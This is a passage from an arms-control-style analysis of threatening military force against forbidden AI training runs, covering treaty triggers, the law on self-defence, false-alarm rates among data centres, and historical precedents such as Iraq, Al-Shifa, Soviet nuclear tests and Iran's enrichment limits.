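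Under the MIRI draft, refusing an inspection is not grounds for force, because Article XII does not include Article X, on inspections, among the articles whose violation can justify it. An undeclared cluster violates Article V, which is on the list, but the attacker must also have credible evidence that the activity there is aimed at superintelligence. The presumption does not supply that evidence for hardware. To use a procedural trigger, the drafters would have to add refusal to the list and decide how strongly it counts as evidence.

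A government may refuse to admit inspectors for reasons other than hiding a training run. The site may hold trade secrets or be used for codebreaking or weapons design, or the government may think the inspectors are spies. A state outside the treaty never agreed to admit inspectors. The coalition could address some of these objections by accepting inspectors from a neutral country, or by letting the owner cover sensitive equipment and limit inspectors to the AI chips. If the state rejects every such offer, its refusal becomes more suspicious, but it is still not evidence of a training run.

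Delay is a harder problem, because a state could agree to an inspection in principle and then argue for weeks about visas and who the inspectors will be while the chips keep running. The coalition could also count the state as complying if it switches the site off until it lets the inspectors in. Outsiders can check a shutdown far more easily than what the chips are computing, because a large site stops giving off heat when it stops running. The training run would be paused while the two sides negotiated the inspection.

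However, a shutdown also cuts off any customers who depend on the site. A government could reasonably refuse to switch off a cloud provider that serves hospitals, so the offer works best for sites used only for AI. The coalition also can't make the offer for sites below the detection limit, because it hasn't found them. But if a state refuses both inspection and shutdown at a site with no evident customers, the coalition has much stronger grounds for suspicion than a power estimate alone would provide.

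### Iraq and Operation Desert Fox

Scher and colleagues cite Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and a UN commission called UNSCOM sent inspectors to oversee the work. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. In December 1998, after the head of the commission reported that Iraq was still not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

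This was close to a procedural trigger. The attackers did not have to measure a hidden stockpile, and Iraq knew what the inspectors wanted and had years to provide it. The line was observable and clearly communicated, but it did not deter Iraq from crossing it.

Iraq's refusals were misleading evidence of weapons. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to obstruct the inspectors, and one was apparently to keep Iran unsure of what he had. A government might likewise refuse to open a data centre to make its rivals think it is further ahead in AI than it is.

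The bombing also deprived the attackers of their best source of information. UN inspectors withdrew just before it began and did not return for almost four years. During that time foreign governments had to rely much more on guesswork, and their mistaken conclusions helped make the case for the invasion. If a coalition bombed one data centre after a refused inspection, it could expect the state to bar inspectors from all its other data centres and to have more reason to hide them.

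The case for using force over a refusal to admit inspectors was also stronger in Iraq than it would be in most AI disputes. Iraq had lost a war, a binding resolution required it to admit inspectors, and its weapons programmes would have taken far longer to produce results than a training run does. Even so, Russia and China objected that the Security Council had not authorised the attack. That experience is a reason to treat a refusal as grounds for sanctions and a demand for shutdown, and to require separate evidence of a forbidden run, such as an informant's account that other sources confirm, before using force.

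### Whether the law allows a strike

The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* notes that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The legality of a strike therefore matters as soon as a coalition threatens one by announcing its red line.

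The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept anticipatory self-defence, or striking first when an attack is about to happen. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes Under International Law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, lists the usual conditions: the threat must be imminent, force must be necessary, and the response must be proportionate.

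Lawyers disagree about how close an attack must be before a state may use force in self-defence. In 1841, after a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*, the American statesman Daniel Webster set out the classic test, which is that the need for self-defence must be instant and leave no moment for deliberation. Some lawyers now argue that a threat is imminent once the victim reaches its last chance to stop it. That reading fits the argument of Scher and colleagues, who rely on Article 51 and argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

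But both readings assume that somebody is going to attack. A training run uses no force against anyone. The attack a rival fears could come only after the government had finished training the model, turned it into a weapon and decided to use it. The nearest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, which the Security Council unanimously condemned as a clear violation of the Charter.

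If the fear is that the AI will escape control, the legal argument is weaker still, because the state training it does not intend an attack. A terrible accident may be a good reason to change the law, but it is hard to describe as the armed attack that Article 51 requires. A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach the 10^24 limit within about a day, but that speed does not strengthen the argument, because the legal test is how soon an attack will come.

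Grimal and Pollard (2023), however, defend some pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, in an article about AI systems that help governments decide on self-defence. They call their position "highly provocative", which suggests it is far from the usual view. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the conflict between Israel and Iran has already widened anticipatory self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine, which they consider harmful. State practice may be moving in the direction the MIRI drafters need, but a coalition could not count on neutral governments to accept its case.

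A procedural trigger would help a coalition show that force was necessary. If the coalition had offered inspection, neutral inspectors and a shutdown, and then tried sanctions, it could plausibly claim to have exhausted the milder options. The trigger would not help it show that an attack was imminent, because a refusal to open a building does not bring an attack closer.

The treaty can change the legal position only for states that sign it. Members agree under Article XII not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, although the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. To bind other states, the coalition would need a Security Council resolution like the ones on Iraq, requiring every state to declare large clusters and admit inspectors. The MIRI draft mentions an appeal to the Security Council only as one of the steps that normally come before force. An appeal would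 be more useful years earlier, to create the duty to admit inspectors, though the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution.

Even when a state has the right to use force, the laws of war limit what it may attack. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it has enough information to conclude that the site makes an effective contribution to military action or is intended to. A private company's training run may make no such contribution, however dangerous the model might become, and in that case the attacker may not target the site.

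If part of a data centre serves the military, the attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians and look for less damaging ways to achieve the same end. That harm can spread widely. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at one data centre in Strasbourg that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. The MIRI draft calls for attackers to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the law, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

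Scher and colleagues considered requiring large clusters to be away from cities but decided against it, partly because they expect that data centres could be shut down without much collateral damage. The outages in the Gulf and Russia in 2026 count against that expectation. In their draft treaty, they do ask members to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, to make inspection easier. Separating the chips would also reduce the harm to bystanders in an attack, but a state outside the treaty has no obligation to do so.

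## How often the alarm would be false

A government that searches many lawful data centres for a few forbidden training runs will get mostly false alarms, even with a good test. Suppose the world has 1,000 large sites and two of them are doing forbidden training. Analysts screen every site with a test that recognises 95 per cent of forbidden sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful ones. They then give the flagged sites a follow-up test that also recognises 95 per cent of forbidden sites but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of lawful ones. These numbers are illustrative.

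| | Forbidden sites | Lawful sites | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2 | 998 | – |
| After the screen | 1.9 | 49.9 | under 4% |
| After the follow-up | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |

The screen raises about 52 alarms, and only about two of them are right, so the chance that a flagged site is forbidden is under 4 per cent. A government deciding on a strike needs this figure. The 95 per cent is the share of forbidden sites that the screen flags, and is easily mistaken for the chance that a flagged site is forbidden.

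The follow-up raises that share to 78 per cent, so more than one strike in five would still hit a lawful site. But requiring both tests misses about 10 per cent of forbidden sites, compared with 5 per cent for the screen alone.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a test = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

The starting odds that a site is forbidden are 2 to 998. An alarm from the screen multiplies them by 19 and a positive follow-up by 95, which gives about 3.6 to 1, or a 78 per cent chance. Better starting odds help as much as a better test. If an informant had already convinced analysts that a site had a one-in-ten chance of being forbidden, an alarm from the screen would raise that to 68 per cent, and a positive follow-up would raise it above 99 per cent.

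False alarms also weaken deterrence. In a country with 100 lawful data centres, the screen has a 99 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If a coalition struck at every such alarm, the chance that a compliant state is attacked (q in the earlier formula) would be close to 1. With both tests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent for a single round, but it rises to about 45 per cent if the coalition repeats the tests every month for a year and the errors in each round are independent.

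### How many sites there are to search

One thousand is a realistic round number, though perhaps low. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centres run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, which held only 48 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. By July 2026 the firm knew of almost 1,500 more large data centres in preparation, according to *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, but this is only a 70 per cent interval and probably leaves out many Chinese sites.

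The search would be much easier if analysts could rule out every site without AI chips. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres. If two of those were forbidden, 28 per cent of the screen's alarms would be correct. A low training limit makes the search harder because it brings in small sites. If two sites among 20,000 were forbidden, the screen would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 15 per cent of the sites that failed both tests would be forbidden.

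Nobody knows how many forbidden runs take place, and if there are none, every alarm is false. The error rates are also guesses. In trials, the on-site monitors described earlier wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 3 per cent of lawful work, but there seem to be no comparable figures for observation from outside.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The figure of 78 per cent assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that both respond to a regular rhythm in a site's power use, and that some lawful sites have this rhythm because they evaluate finished models in bulk. A lawful site wrongly flagged by the screen is then more likely than other lawful sites to be wrongly flagged by the follow-up.

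| Chance that a site which fooled the screen also fools the follow-up | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated mistakes) | 0.5 | 78% |
| 10% | 5 | 27% |
| 20% | 10 | 15% |
| 100% | 50 | under 4% |

In the 20 per cent row, the follow-up can still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because it makes ten mistakes among 998 lawful sites. Analysts who checked it on a random sample of lawful sites would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have to check it on lawful sites that the screen had already wrongly flagged.

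### How sure a government would have to be

Whether 78 per cent is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the probability that a site is forbidden and C the cost of striking a lawful one. Let L be the loss that striking a forbidden site prevents, minus the harm the strike itself does. On average, a strike does more good than harm if P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to

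P > C ÷ (C + L).

If L equals C, the government should be more than 50 per cent sure. If L is nine times C, 10 per cent is enough, and if C is nine times L, it needs 90 per cent.

Many of those who want a threat of force believe that L could be human extinction. If that counts as 8 billion deaths, and a strike would start a war that killed 10 million, the required probability that a site is forbidden is one in 800, or 0.125 per cent. In the example, 0.2 per cent of the 1,000 sites are forbidden, so the rule would allow bombing a site chosen at random, without any test. Counting future generations would lower the required probability further.

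Scher and colleagues do not accept this conclusion, since the MIRI draft agreement requires credible evidence, necessity and proportion. When the stakes are this high, expected value alone does not justify those requirements, so they need another basis.

The coalition could require the same minimum probability that a site is forbidden, however high the stakes. Criminal courts likewise do not lower the standard of proof when the charge is mass murder. A minimum of 90 per cent would rule out a strike based on the screen and the follow-up alone. The coalition would also need evidence about two and a half times as likely to turn up at a forbidden site as at a lawful one. Someone who sincerely expects everyone to die will find any such minimum arbitrary. Its best defence is that officials cannot estimate very small probabilities. No intelligence agency can tell a suspicion of one in 800 from one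 in 80,000, yet under the formula the decision to go to war would depend on that difference.

The formula also assumes that a strike on a forbidden site would prevent the loss. But most runs above 10^24 FLOP would harm nobody, and a strike on a dangerous one might not prevent the loss if the developer had copied the model or another state was training a similar one. Suppose, very pessimistically, that one forbidden run in ten would lead to extinction, and that a strike would prevent this in one case in five. The expected number of lives saved drops from 8 billion to 160 million, and the required probability rises to about 6 per cent, so an alarm from the screen alone would no longer be enough to justify a strike.

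A strike could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. If it had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed everyone, its expected death toll would be 80 million, and the required probability would be 50 per cent. Counting future generations would no longer lower that probability, because they would be lost whether the war or the AI caused the disaster.

A government that adopted the rule would apply it to every alarm, so it might strike 52 sites, about 50 of them lawful. If each strike carried a 1 per cent risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 per cent. After the first mistake, other states would hide their sites and turn inspectors away, which would make later alarms less reliable. Rivals could also adopt the same rule and use it against the government that introduced it. A red line is a policy for many cases, so these combined risks are a good argument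 for fixing a floor in advance.

A high floor means more missed violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that early nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every case, the state gave up its weapons programme, or others discovered the programme, before the state had a bomb. Nuclear programmes take years, so there was time to recover from a missed violation, but there may not be with AI training. But as long as the limit is far below the point of danger, a coalition can tolerate missing a run or two and should put more effort into avoiding false alarms.

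### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1981 the American government repeatedly said the Soviet Union was probably cheating. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive at the time, called a number of tests a "likely violation" while acknowledging "verification uncertainties" in the same sentence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put one explosion at 320 to 640 kilotons.

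The charge depended on a conversion formula, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. Distant stations measured how strongly an explosion shook the ground, and analysts worked out its power, or yield, from

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction.

They had derived A and B from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same bomb looks bigger at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock does not weaken them. The Americans had already seen this effect in Alaska, where they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in 1965 and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

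In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests. They chose one about half as large as the data suggested because they wanted to be sure they didn't underestimate a Soviet explosion. This reduced the risk of missed violations but made false alarms more likely for any test near the limit.

The readings also had random error. The government put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A lawful test at exactly the limit would look like a violation half the time. Combining two independent methods would have cut the factor to 1.6, and combining three to 1.5. But more readings with the Nevada formula could not remove the bias they all shared. Correcting it required data from explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of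 such data once both countries had ratified it, but the United States put off ratification, and the exchange took place only in 1988.

That June, the director of the American arms control agency testified that his government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and he gave this uncertainty as the reason for calling violations likely.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons lawful on paper. A correction can hide real cheating, so the suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence went against it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that neglecting the geology had produced false claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best correction, all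 the Soviet results fell within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. Paine worked for an environmental group, and their article attacks opponents of a test ban, but the Bush administration also dropped the word "likely" in 1990.

In 1988 Soviet scientists observed an American nuclear test in Nevada. The on-site instruments that the US government preferred measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons. The American ambassador said the test was clearly within the limit.

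A similar error could arise when analysts convert a site's power use into training compute, because they have learned this conversion mostly from American data centres. If chips in the accused country do fewer operations per unit of electricity, or stand idle more often, the estimate will be too high for every site there, and collecting more satellite images will not correct it. An error as large as the one in Alaska would make a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP look like 3 × 10^24, three times the MIRI draft's limit. As in the nuclear case, the accused country could let observers watch a run of known size so that analysts could correct their formula. A compute treaty could also excuse occasional slight, accidental breaches. The 1974 agreement excused one or two a year because neither side could predict a bomb's yield exactly.

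### The Al-Shifa factory

The dispute over Soviet tests delayed a treaty but killed nobody. On 20 August 1998 the United States acted on its evidence and destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. The encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory* says the attack killed one employee and wounded eleven. The American government said the factory helped to produce the nerve agent VX and its owners had ties to al-Qaeda, which had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier.

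According to Human Rights Watch, the evidence was intercepted communications and a soil sample with traces of EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the sample was supposedly taken two months before the attack and analysed a month later. That would have left about a month to take a second sample before the attack.

Other parts of the case were soon contradicted. Officials said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the agency that oversees the ban on chemical weapons disagreed, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998). Officials also said they knew of no commercial products from the factory and linked it to Sudan's military-industrial complex. Journalists who went there found that it made medicines and belonged to a businessman who had bought it that year, The Independent reported. The United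 States refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the sample and rejected Sudan's call for a United Nations investigation.

The suspicion may have had some basis. The New York Review of Books cites later testimony in an American court that partly supports the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But that testimony does not specifically implicate the building that the missiles hit.

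A coalition would repeat this mistake if it bombed a data centre because of a single sign that could have several causes, such as one recording of a regular power cycle or an order for unusually fast network cables. The coalition might be right that the country was hiding a forbidden run and still hit the wrong site. Finding out who owns a building and who its customers are takes far less effort than a strike, and reporters did it within days in Khartoum.

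### Iraq in 2003

Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies had far more evidence about Iraq than about Al-Shifa. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The search after the war proved them wrong on all three counts.

Much of the evidence shared the same errors. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not questioned themselves. His story reached them in about a hundred separate reports. The CIA believed that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more suitable for rockets. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the increase in activity analysts saw at suspected chemical sites might have come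 from having more pictures, because the agencies had begun to photograph the sites by satellite more often.

Each of these errors could recur with AI. Three allied governments might report the same hidden training run because they had all spoken to the same dismissed engineer. Counting his account as three separate reports would multiply the odds in the formula three times instead of once. Analysts might read an order for general-purpose chips as preparation for training. If they began to watch a suspected data centre every hour instead of every week, they would see more lorries and bursts of heat even if nothing at the site had changed.

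Iraq's behaviour made these errors more convincing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) notes that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would learn things about his security forces that foreign powers could use to attack his regime.

### Proving that no forbidden run exists

Even an accused state that cooperates fully will find it hard to prove its innocence. Harack and colleagues point out that it is usually easy to show that something exists but often very difficult to show that it does not. A state can open every data centre it has declared and still not prove that there are no others. It can describe what a team of engineers does, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work.

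Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that "we will not prove the negative" in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks about the lessons of arms control for AI. He argues that the amount of proof required is a political choice. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. Daley is concerned mainly with the states that do the checking, but the accused state faces the same problem, since an accuser who does not want to be satisfied can always suggest another hiding place.

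Each further proof a country provides may also reveal secrets, such as how quickly it can assemble computing power or which sites serve its armed forces. Daley describes a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restriction leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand even more access.

A clean search makes a hidden training run less likely, but never rules it out. Suppose a coalition thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden run, and its inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding one if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. That should be enough to call off a strike under any sensible minimum standard of evidence. Under the rule that required only a one in 800 chance, the state would remain a target until a second, independent search also found nothing, which would bring the probability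 just below the threshold. No number of searches will help if analysts treat an empty site as a sign of concealment, as some did in Iraq.

Counting chips is a more promising defence. Harack and colleagues reason that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the smaller any hidden run can be. A lower training limit requires a more complete account. On the assumptions used earlier, 390 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a country with a million of them would have to account for 99.96 per cent to rule out a run of that size within the month. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to account for 96 per cent. A large country might manage 96 per cent, but probably not 99.96 per cent, since chips break, get lost and change hands. Secret chip production would also make the account misleading, though a chip factory is harder to hide than a data centre.

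### How short warning makes errors worse

Follow-up tests, calibration, tracing reports to their sources and counting chips all take time. 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three hours, which might leave time only for the screen. Leaders would then act on alarms that are right less than 4 per cent of the time. If they struck all 52 flagged sites instead of waiting for the follow-up, they would hit, on average, 0.1 more forbidden sites and 49 more lawful ones.

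Waiting for follow-up checks looks much worse if the training run will finish before they do. Daley warns that a regime which detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model supplies "information, not a warning". He proposes monitoring runs continuously, challenging suspicious ones quickly and responding in steps, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access. A coalition that relied on a threat of force would feel the same pressure to act early, but any step it skipped to save time might have exposed a false alarm.

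A second check can sometimes be fast. In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found nothing, and recognised the error within minutes. They could do this because the United States had built independent sensors years before and could read them directly. A coalition has nothing comparable for a data centre in a hostile country, unless that country has agreed to it beforehand.

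When the first alarm is the only evidence, demanding a temporary shutdown is safer than striking, because the site can restart if the alarm was false.

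## How exact the announced line should be

A state can obey a demand to shut down a site without knowing what prompted it, but to avoid further demands it has to know where the limit is. An exact limit makes this clear, but it also permits everything just below it. If training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, a developer can still do as many runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP as it likes. A vague warning may keep a cautious state much further from the limit, but then nobody knows which work is allowed, and the state making the threat may mistake permitted work for a violation.

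Vagueness also restrains cautious governments more than reckless ones. Suppose a coalition keeps its limit secret, and other governments think it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a run of x FLOP crosses the limit is then

(log10 x − 24) ÷ 2.

A government willing to accept a 10 per cent chance of crossing the line would train with up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. One willing to accept an 80 per cent chance would use up to 4 × 10^25. If the coalition published a limit of 10^25, the cautious government could train a larger model than before without crossing it, while the reckless one would have to cut its run by three quarters or knowingly break the limit.

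### Natural stopping places

Some limits are easy to understand without negotiation. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people choose because they expect others to choose them too. He thought limits in war worked similarly. Enemies can refrain from using poison gas without discussing it because "no gas" has one obvious meaning, while "some gas" would require agreement on how much, where and against whom.

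Dan Altman, a political scientist, studied how states get around lines that lack such an obvious meaning. Altman (2015) describes crises as contests in which one state looks for gains it can simply take, and the other draws red lines to stop it. He finds that a line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, hard to verify or incomplete. In his data on land seizures by states since 1918, two thirds targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Grey areas are also where states have disputes to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that clearer borders would have prevented all those seizures, but it does suggest that a determined rival will look for grey areas in a line.

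A limit of 10^24 FLOP has all four weaknesses to some degree. Nothing changes in a model at that point, so a run of 1.1 × 10^24 looks like a trivial breach. The total depends on the counting rule, outsiders cannot measure it, and it leaves out inference. A limit of 10^25 or 10^26 would be slightly less arbitrary, because European and American laws already use those numbers and large developers have had to count their compute against them. A rule that every large site must admit inspectors is closer to Schelling's "no gas", because a state either admits them or refuses.

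### Iran and the enrichment limits

The longest test of exact lines concerns Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed one in *The Red Line*, his speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Netanyahu divided the process into three stages and drew his line, on a cartoon of a bomb, before the end of the second, so that Iran would have to stop before it had enough medium-enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. The UN (2012) reported that he had called for a line for action by the following summer at the latest.

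Netanyahu's reasons for focusing on enrichment resemble those for limiting AI hardware. Enrichment takes years and needs thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which others can see and attack. Iran could make a detonator within a year in a workshop the size of a classroom, and others might never find it. Netanyahu also stressed that his figures came from public reports by international inspectors. Israel and Iran could therefore read the same measurement, which is not possible with a foreign training run.

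Analysts took the line to mean roughly 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Over the next year Iran kept its stock below 200 kilograms, partly by converting some of the material into a form used for reactor fuel, while it continued to install centrifuges. In November 2013 it signed an interim agreement to stop enriching to 20 per cent. This is good evidence that a state will adjust its behaviour to a clear numerical limit, but weaker evidence that the threat worked, because Iran was also under heavy sanctions and about to negotiate.

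After the United States left the later nuclear deal in 2018, the Trump administration drew another exact line. It would not accept an Iranian breakout time of less than one year, according to Brewer and Nephew's *The new red line on Iran will fail*. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. By December 2021, Iran's was probably down to a month, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021). Iran was then well past both the American line and Netanyahu's, but nobody bombed its enrichment plants for another three and a half years.

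The remaining line was enrichment to 90 per cent. Iran enriched to 60 per cent, and in January 2023 it produced very small amounts at 84 per cent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), an American institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, complained that the focus on 90 per cent was far too narrow because Iran was advancing its enrichment in other ways and working on the weapon itself. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, had already criticised the preference for tangible indicators over Iran's goals. Both objections would apply to a compute limit, because a state could collect chips, data and better algorithms without starting a forbidden run.

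Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. The United States joined nine days later, and President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Neither government claimed that Iran had begun to stockpile uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, the date given in *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence*. This time Trump spoke of removing imminent threats, and listed Iran's missiles, navy and allied militias along with its nuclear programme.

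Iran had crossed two lines without an open attack on its enrichment plants, and the plants were then openly attacked while it was apparently still below the third. Other governments could reasonably conclude that staying within an announced limit does not protect a country from attack. The attackers would answer, correctly, that Iran was exploiting the limits to get as close as possible to a bomb. This history would affect how governments judged a threat against AI training, however carefully a coalition chose the threshold.

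Iran also tried to set a red line. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) recounts that in April 2024 the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would reconsider its ban on nuclear weapons if Israel attacked the sites. The next day Israel destroyed air-defence equipment that guarded one of them but left the site itself alone. Israel, too, had acted just short of a line, and by weakening Iran's defences it made that line easier to cross in 2025.

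### Syria and Taiwan

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria would be a red line for him and would change his calculus. He did not specify how many weapons he meant or how the United States would respond. The Syrian government began with small attacks, and in June 2013 the United States responded by promising military aid to the rebels. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US estimate. Obama prepared to strike but first asked Congress for approval. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and over the next year Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept or rebuilt some of its capability and used sarin again in 2017.

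The small attacks suggest that the phrase "a whole bunch" left Syria room to experiment. But an exact number would not have changed the decision in August 2013, because an attack that large crossed the line on any reading. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) points out that an adversary can ignore even a well-drawn line. Syria is better evidence about resolve than about wording. It also shows that a government can get something by threatening force after a violation if it has a demand ready that the other side can meet.

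With Taiwan, the United States is vague mainly about how it would respond to an invasion. China has not invaded, but this may have less to do with that vagueness than with the difficulty of crossing the strait, the damage to its economy or a belief that it benefits from waiting. What counts as an invasion is also not fully clear, because a customs blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island might not qualify.

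China's red line for Taiwan is a formal declaration of independence, according to DW's *Political 'red lines'* (2024). Taiwan has its own army, elections and currency but has never made that declaration. Beijing's 2005 law adds a much vaguer condition, allowing force if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted. Taiwan can avoid declaring independence, but it cannot know which of its other actions Beijing would count as exhausting those possibilities.

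American policy on Taiwan suggests that a threatening state can be exact about the forbidden act and vague about the punishment. President Kennedy did this in September 1962, when he warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba and said only that "the gravest issues would arise". The warning failed to stop the missiles, which Moscow had already decided to send. But when American aircraft photographed them in October, nobody could plausibly claim they were permitted, and Kennedy was free to choose a blockade over an air strike. A coalition that had promised to bomb any site above 10^24 FLOP would have to choose between bombing one that reached 1.1 × 10^24 and breaking its word.

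### Three ways to word a limit on training

| Announced limit | How to comply | What stays possible beneath it | How to cross it unknowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Keep each run below the total | Repeated runs of 9 × 10^23; longer inference | A company counts differently, or does not tell its government |
| No cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Build smaller sites | Twenty linked sites with 9,900 each | An operator replaces old chips with faster ones |
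| No "bid for AI dominance" | Unclear | Unclear | A government publishes an ambitious plan, or a company a very good model |

The compute limit is exact only if the coalition also publishes the rule for counting compute. The coalition also has to consider how much the other government knows. A company can finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP on rented chips in a day, and its government may learn about the run from the coalition. A published limit would give that government a reason to require reports from its companies, but passing the law and setting up an office to check the reports would take perhaps a year.

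A cluster cap is easier for a government to enforce at home, because officials can see power contracts and building permits months ahead. An operator could still breach the cap by accident, for example by upgrading its chips. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so replacing 9,000 H100s one for one would put 22,500 H100-equivalents in the same building. The coalition could avoid this by requiring owners to report upgrades and giving them a few months to move the excess.

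In defence of vague wording such as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's phrase about dominance, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that legal terms such as "reasonable" are deliberately vague and still constrain people, whereas tax law is exact and, in their view, particularly fragile. They have a point about evasion, since taxpayers do arrange their affairs around exact figures. But a court applies the word "reasonable" after hearing both sides, and people can learn its meaning from thousands of earlier judgments. A state that feels threatened would decide for itself whether another had crossed a red line, with no earlier cases to guide it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks between governments to clarify the phrase, in which case a government should not use it to justify a strike until those talks have done so.

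A state could cross the vague line without doing anything itself. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, who runs the private company Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". An analyst in Beijing might read this as an American bid for dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

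### Secret indicators, warning zones and advance notice

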